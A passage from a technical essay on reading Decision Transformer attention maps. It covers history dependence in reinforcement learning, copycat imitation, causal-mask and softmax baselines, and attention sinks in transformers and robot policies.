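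Makkuva and colleagues also tried a chain in which the next symbol depends on the previous one and not on the current one, so the residual connection alone isn't enough. With the ordinary causal mask, their transformers failed to learn this rule at any depth and predicted the long-run average. The models learned it when attention was restricted to a window of recent symbols (up to about 50 for a single layer). This result favours the critics in that limiting attention to recent steps can make training easier, but it doesn't show that a filled triangle in a trained model is evidence of a mistake.

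### Belief states and old returns

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the dynamics are Markovian but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which may not determine the state. The best it can do is maintain a belief state, which assigns each possible state a probability given all observations and actions so far. After taking action $a_t$ and observing $o_{t+1}$, it updates the belief $b_t$ to

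$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)}{P(o_{t+1} \mid a_t, b_t)}$$

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief to predict the next state. The factor $O$ is the probability of the new observation if the state is $s'$, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that has the belief state can act optimally without the rest of the history, but computing the belief may require observations from long ago.

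In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small single-layer transformers to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$. They derived that the attention weight should shrink by a factor of $1-3x$ with each step back, and the trained weights closely followed this rule.

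With $x = 0.15$, the factor is 0.55, and a symbol ten steps back gets about a quarter of a per cent of the current symbol's weight. This appears on an attention map as a band along the diagonal. The band looks like the pattern critics of the DT expect from a Markovian task, even though the current symbol alone is not enough in this task. With $x = 0.05$, the hidden state changes more slowly, so old evidence stays useful for longer, and a symbol ten steps back gets about 20 per cent of the current symbol's weight.

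The process has no actions or rewards, and the rule does not hold in detail when the first layer has many heads. Still, theory predicts the shape of the attention map in this case, and the prediction comes from partial observability.

Belief states are also the basis of the proof by Wang, Liu and colleagues that old RTGs, which add only a record of past rewards, are redundant. The update equation contains observations and actions but no rewards. Since the belief state is enough for an optimal decision, the past rewards add nothing, and the policy can shrink accordingly:

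$$\pi(a_t \mid \hat{R}_{t-k+1}, \dots, \hat{R}_t, h_t) \;\to\; \pi(a_t \mid \hat{R}_t, h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ stands for the observations and actions in a context of $k$ steps.

Fully observed tasks are the special case in which the belief puts probability 1 on a single state.

The proof has two gaps when applied to a DT. First, it concerns optimal decisions, whereas a DT imitates recorded ones, so it applies only if past rewards also carry no information about how the behaviour policy acts. Second, the belief state depends on the whole history, but the model's context holds only $k$ steps, so a reward inside the context could reflect something the agent observed before the context began.

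Wang and colleagues list exceptions of their own. In tasks outside the standard framework, the agent may need the rewards to update its belief. If someone outside the system sets changing goals by a rule that the model can't infer from its input, the sequence of past goals carries more information than the latest goal. Even where rewards are redundant in theory, they can help a network learn to distinguish two states that look nearly alike but give very different rewards. When a model needs past rewards, Wang and colleagues would include them in the observation rather than give them separate tokens.

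### A cue at step 1 and a turn at step 50

How far back a task requires an agent to remember is something one can define without looking at any model. Ni and colleagues define the policy memory length as the smallest $n$ such that, given the last $n$ observations and the actions between them, the policy's next action is independent of everything earlier. They define reward and transition memory lengths in the same way, for the expected reward and the next observation. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ with the shortest memory, they prove that

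$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}},\, m_{\text{transit}})$$

In a Markov decision process both terms on the right are at most 1, which gives the memoryless optimum from before.

The bound can be very loose. In the Repeat First task, the agent earns a reward whenever its action repeats the first observation of the episode. The reward can depend on something 831 steps back, but a policy memory of 2 is enough because the agent can copy its previous action. Key-to-Door also has a short policy memory length by their estimate, even though its reward depends on the distant past. The bright cells at the key in Chen and colleagues' map may therefore come more from predicting the return than from choosing actions.

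In the T-maze task, the policy itself needs memory. AIhub's *memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a version in which the first observation is red or green, and the colour determines which way to turn at a later junction. In a 50-step episode of Ni and colleagues' version, the agent sees at step 1 whether the goal is up or down, walks right along a corridor for 49 steps, and turns at step 50. It loses 1/49 for each step it is behind schedule and receives 1 for reaching the goal. An agent that remembers the cue can score 1.0, while one that acts only on the current observation has to guess and scores 0.5 on average.

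The policy memory length is 50. A DT with a context of 20 timesteps would also have to guess the turn, since the cue drops out of its input at step 21. With a context of 50 timesteps, its input has 149 tokens. The cue is token 2, and the model predicts the turn at token 149.

In a model with a single attention layer, the last token has to take the cue directly from the token that contains it, so the attention weight between them must contribute to the decision, even if it looks small on the map. A Markovian task never gives a prediction this specific. Ni and colleagues' agents had one layer, the depth that worked best, and solved mazes of up to 1,500 steps.

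The prediction weakens with more layers. In the first layer, the state token at step 49 can attend to the cue and add it to its own vector. In the second, the last token can get the cue by attending to step 49. The bottom row of the final map would then look local, although the turn depends entirely on step 1. The evidence of that dependence would be in the first layer's map, in the row for step 49.

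Transformers do store summaries of the past in their intermediate tokens. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on symbols from processes with hidden states, then fitted a linear map from the model's internal vectors at every position in the context to the correct belief state at that position. The map recovered the beliefs closely, including an intricate fractal pattern that vanished when they shuffled the pairing between inputs and beliefs. The summaries are therefore available to later tokens, but the study did not test whether later tokens use them.

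In the T-maze, every map can look fairly local with only three layers. The cue can move from step 1 to step 18 in the first layer, to step 35 in the second and to step 50 in the third, without any head attending more than 17 steps back.

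## Why history can matter in a Markovian task

An agent in the T-maze needs its history because the junction doesn't show the cue. A hopper's current state fully describes its body, but a recording of the hopper may not include which policy was acting. A DT learns to predict recorded actions, so it can lower its training loss by using earlier steps that help identify the policy, even when the environment is Markovian.

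### Two policies in one dataset

Suppose half the trajectories in a dataset come from an expert that always takes action +1 in a certain state, and half from a weaker policy that always takes 0 there. Both reach the state equally often. A model that sees only the state and minimises squared error predicts the average, 0.5, which neither policy takes there. According to *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024), researchers tried other losses because models trained this way can't represent several modes of action.

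Now let the model also see one earlier action. Say the expert pushed hard at that earlier step with probability 0.9, and the weaker policy with probability 0.2. If the recording shows a hard push, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{expert} \mid \text{push}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

and the best prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.82. A second hard push, independent of the first once the policy is known, raises it to 0.95. If the model sees one earlier action and it wasn't a hard push, the prediction falls to 0.11. Averaged over all the cases, the squared error is 0.25 with the state alone, 0.13 with one earlier action and 0.08 with two.

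More generally, if one policy $z$ acts throughout a trajectory, then

$$P(z \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t) \propto P(z) \prod_{i<t} \pi_z(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The environment's transition probabilities cancel because they are the same for every policy. The formula also doesn't discount older actions, so an action from 19 steps ago is as informative as the latest one if the policies differ equally in the states where the two actions were taken. Nothing in such data favors concentrating attention near the diagonal. In Piotrowski and colleagues' experiments, the attention weights flattened out as the hidden state changed more slowly. Here, the hidden state is the identity of the acting policy, which doesn't change during an episode.

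The current state can be enough to identify the policy without any history. An expert halfcheetah may run at speeds the medium policy never reaches, in which case its velocity alone identifies the policy. History helps where different policies pass through similar states.

### What the return-to-go already reveals

During training, the RTG comes from the same recording as the actions, so it is also evidence of which policy was acting. If the policies are memoryless, the RTG and the earlier actions are independent given the policy and the current state, so their likelihoods multiply. If only the expert achieves the given RTG from this state, the model can be certain of the policy and history adds nothing. If the RTG is 1.5 times as likely under the expert, it raises the probability of the expert to 0.6, and two hard pushes raise it further to 0.97.

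How much history can add beyond the RTG therefore depends on how much the policies' returns overlap. Early in an episode, the RTG should separate a medium policy from an expert fairly well, because their scores are far apart. Near the end, it should separate them less well, because little return remains for either. Ni and colleagues built DT-JEPA partly because trajectories with very different states and actions can have similar returns.

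At run time, the past actions are the model's own. Suppose the user's target return again favours the expert by a factor of 1.5, but the model's previous action wasn't a hard push. The probability of the expert drops to 0.16, and so does the predicted action. That prediction would be right for a recording, but the user asked for a high return and gets an action close to the weaker policy's. Using history can therefore lower the score even though it improves imitation.

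### Mixed data in D4RL

The medium-expert datasets, which combine equal parts from two policies, closely resemble the example. In *Merging Decision Transformers*, Lawson and Qureshi (2023) found that removing attention hurt all the models trained on medium-expert data, but only the hopper models among those trained on purely medium or purely expert data. That fits the example, although removing attention also cuts the model off from the RTG, which may have been enough to identify the policy.

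Medium-replay mixes many more policies. Successive versions of a policy can earn nearly the same return but move differently, so the RTG probably identifies the policy less well here.

Ni and colleagues use halfcheetah's dynamics to argue for local attention, but their maps come from medium-replay data, which they describe in their appendix as a broad mixture of behaviours. If old actions help distinguish those behaviours, the DT's diffuse map may suit the data it learned from. In the proof of their performance bound, they even write the behaviour policy as a function of the last $K$ timesteps, not of the current state alone.

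DT-JEPA's more local map also doesn't mean that the model as a whole uses less history. It predicts the future using a separate encoder that reads the last 20 timesteps, so information about the acting policy can affect the action without appearing in the map. When Ni and colleagues kept the history fixed on walker2d and sampled different predicted futures, the distribution of actions clearly changed.

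They also varied the context length. These are the gains in DT-JEPA's normalised score when $K$ rises from 5 to 20:

| Body | medium | medium-replay | medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5.6 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| Walker2d | 5.9 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Halfcheetah | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Medium-replay gains most on every body, as one would expect if history helps to identify the policy. But the medium data also gain, which a mixture of policies can't explain because those data come from a single policy. Medium-expert gains no more than medium, though it may have less room to improve because its scores are already near or above 100. $K$ also sets how much of the future the model learns to predict, so the gains don't come from a longer history alone. The table weakly supports the mixture account and doesn't suggest that the older steps are useless.

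### Copying the last action

Researchers knew well before anyone plotted a DT's attention that history can also do harm. Much of the evidence comes from behavioural cloning, which simply imitates recorded actions.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. On the road it then brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when it brakes.

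They tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to the model's input in several tasks, including hopper. For hopper, the comparison model got random noise in place of the previous action. All the models predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do the task as well as the others or failed completely. In the video game Pong, the model with the extra input predicted held-out actions better but scored worse.

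They also cite a driving experiment by another group in which a model given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than a model without them. But when driving, the model with past positions covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, though the collision counts varied a lot.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use the term "copycat problem" for a model learning to repeat the expert's previous action. If a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and setting off when it turns green, a model that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at the step where the driver switches from brake to throttle. It would be 99 per cent accurate on a 100-step recording, but a car it drove would never leave the light. Wen and colleagues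 expect copying when expert actions are strongly correlated over time and the model can easily recover past actions from its input.

They tested this on six simulated bodies with the velocities hidden, giving the imitator the two latest observations. After training, they let the imitator act and fitted a small network to predict each of its actions from the previous nine, then did the same for the expert. On all six, the imitator's actions were easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's were. On hopper, the prediction error for the imitator was about an eighth of the error for the expert. One imitator in walker2d kept its right knee extended and fell over, and some in halfcheetah never started moving.

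Yet the second observation was useful, because it let the model infer velocities. Halfcheetah's reward was −38 with one observation and 820 with two, against 1,336 for the expert. To discourage the shortcut, Wen and colleagues then trained the model to discard any information about the previous action that wasn't also informative about the current one. This raised halfcheetah's reward to 1,250 and hopper's from 293 to 1,086.

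A DT doesn't have to recover its past actions, since they are in its input as tokens. When it chooses an action with $K=20$, the previous action is token 57 of 59. If attention weights reflect reliance at all, a DT that copied this action would have a bright cell two columns from the diagonal of its attention map, which is nearly ideal by the critics' standard. The map would be scattered if the DT instead used all 19 earlier actions to work out which policy to imitate. The Trajectory Transformer's attention to past actions, which Janner and colleagues likened to action smoothing, could likewise be useful or just copying.

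### Measuring the leak

Wen and colleagues' test compares how predictable two policies are, but doesn't establish whether the imitator draws on something it should ignore. Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, therefore define the problem through conditional independence. There is no harmful leakage if

$$A^I_t \perp A^E_{t-1} \mid A^E_t$$

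where $A^I_t$ is the imitator's action and $A^E_{t-1}$ and $A^E_t$ are the expert's previous and current actions. In words, once we know what the expert does now, what the expert did a moment ago should tell us nothing more about what the imitator does.

In the traffic light example, whenever the driver presses the throttle, the copycat does too, except at the first such step, where the driver's previous action was to brake. The copycat fails the test because its output varies with the driver's previous action even when the driver's current action is the same.

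Seo and colleagues measure such failures with a statistic called HSCIC, whose average is zero exactly when the independence holds (for suitable settings). They estimate it from the recordings and the model's internal representation of the history, so they can penalise leakage during training without letting the model act.

The condition is too strict for mixed data, though. In the two-policy example, on steps where the recorded action is +1, the best possible predictor outputs 0.82 if the previous action was a hard push and 0.11 if it wasn't. It fails the test even though it makes the best use of the available evidence. Seo and colleagues assume a single expert and a history that contains everything the expert knew about the state. Medium-expert and medium-replay data violate the first assumption, so a leakage test on them would have to distinguish copying past actions from using them to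 identify the policy.

### Robot policies with long contexts

Recent work on robot arms has also found the opposite failure. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared imitators trained by regression with diffusion policies, which generate actions the way a diffusion planner generates trajectories and so can choose one mode instead of averaging. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous one, then divided its error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's. A ratio above 1 suggests copying, while a ratio below 1 means the policy's actions are harder to predict from the previous action than the expert's are.

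On three simulated tasks, the regression policies had ratios above 1. The diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, even though they received 16 past timesteps as input. Torne and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the diffusion policies underuse past actions. The two-policy example suggests how this could happen. A diffusion policy that ignores history would avoid the useless 0.5, but it could pick +1 at one step and 0 at the next. But random sampling also makes actions less predictable, so a low ratio doesn't by itself prove that a policy ignores its history.

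Torne and colleagues have the policy predict its past actions along with the future ones. This brought the ratio close to the expert's. It also improved average performance on six simulated tasks by over 60 per cent compared with the same policies without past-action prediction, and by over 30 per cent compared with policies that had almost no history. They also trained the image encoder on short contexts and then froze it, mainly to save memory and time.

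*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) complicates this explanation. Its policies all predicted past actions from the start, and a longer context still didn't always help. In a direct comparison, freezing the encoder helped on most tasks, with or without past-action prediction. The network design differed from Torne and colleagues', so this isn't an exact replication, but the result suggests that part of the original gain came from the frozen encoder.

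The content of the demonstrations also matters. For *CroSTAta*, Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2025) recorded simulated robots making mistakes and recovering from them. They caused the mistakes by briefly giving the demonstrating policy false information, such as wrong object positions. Training on these recordings gave better results than training on clean successes, across several ways of processing history. Even so, transformers with ordinary attention over the full history sometimes did worse than one with no history. A modified attention mechanism, which weights past states by their relation to the current one, raised success at inserting a peg from 7.7 to 18.3 per cent. On a box-carrying task, all the methods did about equally well. Minelli and colleagues attribute this to the lack of meaningful corrections in the demonstrations.

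### People as demonstrators

A person's next movement can depend on things that no camera or joint sensor records. Someone may pause for a second before grasping a tool, while the arm and the tool stay still. The state is the same at the start and end of the pause, but the next action is different. To predict when the pause will end, a model needs information about how long it has lasted.

Torne and colleagues list several such hidden influences: a preferred strategy, the stage of the task, and a style of movement, such as speed or curvature. Three of their simulated tasks use demonstrations from several people, so the imitator has to infer a strategy from what has happened so far and stick to it. This extends the two-policy example to more policies, each of which may have a memory.

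The gains from history on these tasks fit that account, but they could also have another cause. The policies work partly from camera images, where an arm can hide an object, so history may help by filling in hidden state as well as by capturing the demonstrator's habits. A cleaner test would give the model the full simulator state and check whether older steps still improve its predictions of the human's actions. The maze recordings in D4RL don't need this test because their controller has memory by design, in the form of a list of waypoints.

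### Four places to look for a dependency

Whether "history matters" is therefore four separate questions, and each has its own kind of evidence:

| Dependency in | Do old steps... | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | change the odds of the next state or reward, given the current state and action? | Examine the simulator's rules |
| The data | help to predict the recorded action, given the current state and RTG? | Compare prediction errors with and without them |
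| The best policy | allow an agent to earn a higher return? | Derive it from the task |
| The trained model | affect the action the model chooses? | Change them and compare the actions |

In hopper-medium-expert, neither the environment nor the best policy depends on history beyond the current state, but the data probably does wherever the two policies pass through similar states with similar returns. The copycat model at the traffic light depends on the previous action far more than good driving requires.

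An attention map is supposed to test which past steps the trained model relies on. The critics compare it with the dependencies in the environment and the best policy, but training pushes the model towards the dependencies in the data. A scattered map on medium-replay could therefore come from a model that has learned its data well. Anyone who calls the map a fault would have to show either that the old steps don't help predict the recorded actions, or that they do but using them lowers the model's return.

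## How causal masking and softmax shape the map

The causal mask and the softmax create part of the pattern in every attention map, whatever the task or recordings. They shape even the map of a head with no preference among the tokens it can see. Without knowing what that map looks like, one can't tell whether a trained head is scattered or local, or whether it favours early steps.

The upper triangle of the map is empty because of the causal mask, not because the model learned to leave it empty. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), which uses a DT to control traffic lights for emergency vehicles, reports that without the mask, training accuracy rose above 99.5 per cent because the model could look up the actions it had to predict. In evaluation, however, the controller did worse than one of the comparison methods.

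### A head with no preference

Suppose all the scaled dot products are equal. Token $i$ can see $i$ tokens, itself included, so the softmax gives each of them a weight of $1/i$. For four tokens the map is:

| Attending token | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column average | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

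No row favours any token, yet the first column's average is about eight times the last one's. Every row contributes to the first column, and the top rows contribute a lot because they have so few tokens to choose from. Only one row contributes to the last column. In general, column $j$ of an $n$-token map averages

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\frac{1}{i}$$

A Decision Transformer (DT) on hopper has 59 tokens. If each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token, the attention weight averaged over all 59 rows is 0.079 in the first column and 0.0003 in the last, a ratio of 275.

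The short top rows also brighten the upper end of the diagonal. In the 59-token map, the diagonal cell in row 3 is about 20 times as bright as the one in row 59. The diagonal and the first column have the same average weight, because both have $1/i$ in row $i$. Someone looking for either local attention or attention to the distant past could find support in this map, although the head has learned nothing.

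Averaging each column over only the rows that can attend to it reduces the bias toward earlier columns but doesn't remove it. The four averages become 0.52, 0.36, 0.29 and 0.25. Comparing weights within a single row avoids the problem, and in a DT's final layer only the bottom row affects the action anyway.

This tilt toward early steps matters for Key-to-Door, where Chen and colleagues superimposed the attention weights from all timesteps of an episode. If superimposing means adding, a head that attends equally to every visible step would produce large totals at the start of the episode, when the agent picks up the key. The bright cells at the key are therefore weaker evidence than they look. The agent reaches the door at the end, where equal attention would produce the smallest totals, so masking is a less likely explanation for the bright cells there.

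One can also summarise a row by its mean lag, the average distance back to the tokens it attends to. With no preference, the lags in row $i$ run from 0 to $i-1$ with equal weight, so the mean is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + (i-1)}{i} = \frac{i-1}{2}$$

If attention were spread evenly, the mean lag for the last state in a 59-token window would be 29 tokens. A measured mean lag of 29 would therefore mean that the head has no overall leaning towards recent or old tokens, so it wouldn't show that the head had learned to attend to distant tokens.

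### Tokens and timesteps

The baseline depends on the number of tokens, which complicates the comparison between the DT and DDT, the variant that keeps returns-to-go out of the sequence. With the 30 timesteps that Wang and colleagues used, the last state token can see 89 tokens in the DT but only 59 in DDT. If neither model had any preference, their bottom rows would compare as follows:

| Last state token, uniform attention | DT | DDT |
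|---|---|---|
| Weight on each token | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Weight on the last six tokens | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| Mean lag in tokens | 44 | 29 |
| Weight on the current and previous timestep | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| Mean lag in timesteps | 14.7 | 14.7 |

Before training, DDT looks much more local than the DT when distance is counted in tokens. A diagonal band six cells wide holds one and a half times as much weight in DDT as in the DT, partly because six tokens reach back to the action three steps ago in DDT but only to the action two steps ago in the DT. When distance is counted in timesteps, the two baselines are almost identical, and the DT's is slightly more local.

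This factor of one and a half can't produce a sharp diagonal by itself. But Wang and colleagues compared their maps by eye, so it is unknown how much of the contrast would remain after correcting for it. A fair comparison would take the bottom row of each map, add up the weights within each timestep, and divide by the share that uniform attention would give. For example, a weight of 20 per cent on the current and previous timesteps combined would be 3.6 times the uniform share in DT and 3.9 times in DDT.

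The difference between tokens and timesteps is even larger for the Trajectory Transformer, which uses 15 tokens per hopper timestep, so the torso angle from one timestep earlier is 15 columns away. In a DT, 15 columns span five timesteps. Entropy, which Huang and colleagues used to describe the DT's dispersed attention, needs a similar correction because its maximum is the logarithm of the number of visible tokens. Attention spread evenly over 89 tokens has an entropy of 4.49, compared with 4.08 over 59 tokens.

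### The start of an episode

At step 5 of an episode, a DT has only 14 real tokens, however long its window. Programs usually fill the rest of the window with blank padding tokens and mask them, so the 14 real tokens share all the attention weight. If that weight were spread evenly, the current and previous timesteps would get 36 per cent of it, compared with 5.6 per cent in a full 30-step window.

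Wang and colleagues averaged over the first 1,000 steps and don't mention padding. If those steps form one unbroken episode, only 29 windows are partly empty, and the baseline for the two latest timesteps rises from 5.6 to 6.1 per cent. If the hopper falls and restarts every 200 steps, 145 windows are partly empty and the baseline is 8.0 per cent. A policy that falls often therefore gets a map that looks more local. This can't explain why DDT's hopper map is the more local one, because DDT is the stronger policy.

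All this assumes that the program masks the padding. If it doesn't, heads can put weight on the blank tokens, and part of the apparent attention to old timesteps falls on steps that never happened. Padding on the left keeps the current state in the same column. If the program pads on the right instead, the current state starts near the left edge and moves right as the episode goes on, so an average over steps mixes current states with old ones.

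### Why no cell is ever empty

Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that softmax can't cut any token out completely, however long the sequence. Every cell that the mask allows therefore has some weight.

Any head with a causal mask and a softmax has a full lower triangle, including one that attends almost entirely to the current state. Kim and colleagues were right that the DT's full triangle doesn't reflect the data, but they attributed it to computing weights from queries and keys rather than to the mask and softmax. Only the relative brightness of the cells shows what the head has learned.

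Softmax also makes sharp attention harder in long windows. To put 99 per cent of the weight on one of five tokens, a head needs a scaled dot product about 6.0 higher for that token than for the other four. With 59 tokens the gap must be 8.7, because the exponentials of the other 58 tokens add up in the softmax denominator. A gap of 6.0 would put only 87 per cent of the weight on the top token and spread the rest over the other 58.

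### Attention sinks

Softmax makes the weights in a row add up to 1 even when no token is useful. For example, a head may attend to the step when the hopper's foot last touched the ground, but the window may contain no such step. The head cannot give every token a weight of zero. It can spread its weight evenly, which adds an average of irrelevant values to the token's vector, or it can learn to put the weight somewhere harmless. The first token is convenient because, under causal masking, it is the only one that every other token can attend to. A token that receives large weights regardless of its content is called an attention sink.

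*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting a head as having a sink if the weights in its first column average more than 0.3. By this measure, 99 per cent of the heads in the language model LLaMA3-8B had a sink on ordinary text. On random tokens 91 per cent still did, so the sink can't depend on the meaning of the text. The sink vanished when the input was a single repeated token, because all positions then have the same internal vectors.

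"When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models: An Empirical View" traces the large weights on the first token, called attention sinks, to that token's key. The key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it acts like a constant added to that token's attention score. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters trained with sigmoid attention, which sets each weight independently and does not require a row to sum to 1.

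This measure also has a uniform baseline. Gu and colleagues used 64 tokens, and at that length a head that attends uniformly averages 0.07 in the first column, far below the 0.3 threshold. With nine tokens or fewer, the same head would exceed 0.3 and count as having a sink. A DT with a context of three timesteps has only eight tokens when it chooses an action, so the test would be meaningless there.

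#### What a sink is good for

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they keep a deep model from blending its tokens until they are hard to tell apart. They changed one word of the input to the language model Gemma 7B and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that opens the text and usually serves as the sink.

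They also trained language models of about 120 million parameters under different conditions:

| Trained with BOS always first? | BOS present when tested? | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Yes | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |

The model in the first two rows depends heavily on a token that is identical in every text and so carries no information about any particular one. But removing BOS also gives the model a kind of input that was absent from its training, so the jump in the loss doesn't measure how valuable a sink is in general. The model in the last row never had a fixed opening marker, used whatever token came first as its sink, and predicted text about as well.

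One head in Gemma 7B shows how a sink can mislead a reader of attention maps. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. Its average map would be mostly a bright first column, although the head's function is visible only in the few rows where it attends to an apostrophe. The touchdown head could likewise produce a bright left edge in every window that contains no touchdown.

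If softmax creates the need for a sink, giving heads another way to output almost nothing should remove the sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each head's output by a learned gate that depends on the query and is often close to zero. Models with these gates, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, had no attention sink. The gate comes after the softmax, so the weights in the map still add up to 1 when the gate is close to zero. The map can therefore look sensible at a timestep when the head contributes almost nothing.

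### The mask's own pull towards early tokens

Softmax explains why a head needs somewhere to put spare weight. The mask favours the first token in another way, which builds up over several layers. In the four-token example, the last token's row in one layer is 0.25 throughout. After a second uniform layer, the last token has taken in an average of all four tokens' first-layer outputs, and these already contain a lot of token 1. Multiplying the two maps gives the last token's overall mixture:

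| Uniform layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The second row is the same as the earlier column averages. With 59 tokens and three layers, the first token makes up 20 per cent of the last token's mixture, although it gets only 1.7 per cent of the last token's weight in each layer.

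Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every mixture approaches 1, even if the weights in each layer depend on content. Restricting each token to a window of recent ones slows this process but doesn't stop it. A position encoding that favours nearby tokens counteracts it, and the outcome depends on the balance between the two effects.

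Their theorems cover networks made only of attention, with one head per layer and no residual connections. In a DT, the residual connections should weaken the effect. A DT on hopper also has only three layers, whereas the theorems apply as depth increases without limit. The bias needn't appear in any single map, so it doesn't directly imply a bright first column. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes the two phenomena as related and calls practical solutions to such problems an open question.

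A November 2026 study of Mamba provides evidence that softmax isn't the whole explanation. Mamba is a kind of sequence model that carries information forward in a running state and has no softmax attention. Its output can still be written as a sum over earlier tokens, and the coefficients form a "hidden attention" matrix. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat et al., 2026) reports this matrix for Falcon-Mamba-7B. The weight was fairly evenly distributed in the early layers but concentrated increasingly on the first token with depth, and that token dominated in the last layers. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that later tokens' vectors are drawn towards the first token's direction or its opposite.

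The coefficients of a Mamba layer can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those for transformers. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Gu and colleagues' measure to account for this and applied it to a sample of 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. Even so, the result fits an explanation that processing tokens in order is enough to give the first one a special role. It doesn't contradict the sigmoid experiment, since the two kinds of model may produce the same pattern through different mechanisms. If someone replaces a DT's attention with Mamba, a focus on the oldest token could therefore return in another form.

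### Sinks in transformer policies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models. The most direct evidence from a policy concerns π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. It generates actions in chunks of 50 by refining random noise in steps. Earlier work noticed high attention on the first and last actions of the chunk and called those actions sinks.

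*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared these weights with a uniform baseline. If the model had no preference, two tokens out of 50 would get 4.0 per cent of the attention among actions, but they actually got 5.4 per cent on average. The small excess came from the model's position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Without the rotation in the first layer, the share fell back to 4.0 per cent. When Zheng and colleagues gave the two extreme positions to tokens in the middle of the chunk, the excess moved to those tokens.

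The BOS token, which comes before the images and the instruction, did resemble a sink. In 12 of the 18 layers, it received more attention than all the image tokens combined, and more than all the language tokens combined. In one early layer it received 78 per cent of the attention, while the image tokens received 1 per cent and the language tokens 11 per cent. It also had small value vectors, as sinks in language models do.

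π0.5 lets all actions in a chunk attend to one another in both directions, unlike a DT. A second policy that Zheng and colleagues examined, SmolVLA, has causal attention among its actions and no BOS token, and it showed no concentration on the first and last actions. Sinks need not be at the start in models without a causal mask. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in an image generator the token with the most attention was the first one less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

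*ReLIC* (Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) presents a causal policy designed to account for attention sinks. The policy controls a simulated robot that searches houses for small objects, and it can use up to 64,000 steps of experience. Successive camera images are so alike that a head often has nothing new to attend to. Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues therefore added learned keys and values that belong to no timestep to every layer, so that heads could put their weight there instead. They report that this addition is essential for the policy to learn from its history. This suggests that spare attention weight is a real problem in long-context policies, but it doesn't measure how often an unmodified policy develops a sink.

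No published study seems to have measured sinks in a Decision Transformer (DT), but evidence from language models suggests they may be weak there. Barbero and colleagues found almost none in models trained on contexts of 128 tokens, and a DT on hopper has a context of 59 tokens. Gu and colleagues saw the sink disappear when they trained on too little data, and D4RL's datasets are tiny compared with those used to train language models.

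A DT also has no fixed opening token. Its first column contains the oldest RTG in the window, and another RTG replaces it at the next timestep. In the first layer, a token's key depends only on its own content and timestep, so the key doesn't show whether the token is first in the window. A head in that layer could single out the first token only by preferring older timesteps or higher RTGs in general. Kim and colleagues' first-layer map shows no sign of either preference, as its RTG columns are the pale ones.

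From the second layer on, the first token stands out because it is the only one that has attended to nothing but itself. For the same reason, it contains no information about later input. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point this out for language models in *BOS Summary*. When they let the BOS token attend to the whole prompt in one layer, later tokens gave it less weight and gave the content more. In a DT, the first token contains only one old RTG and its timestep in every layer, so later tokens can get nothing else from it, however bright its column is.

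### The counselling transformer

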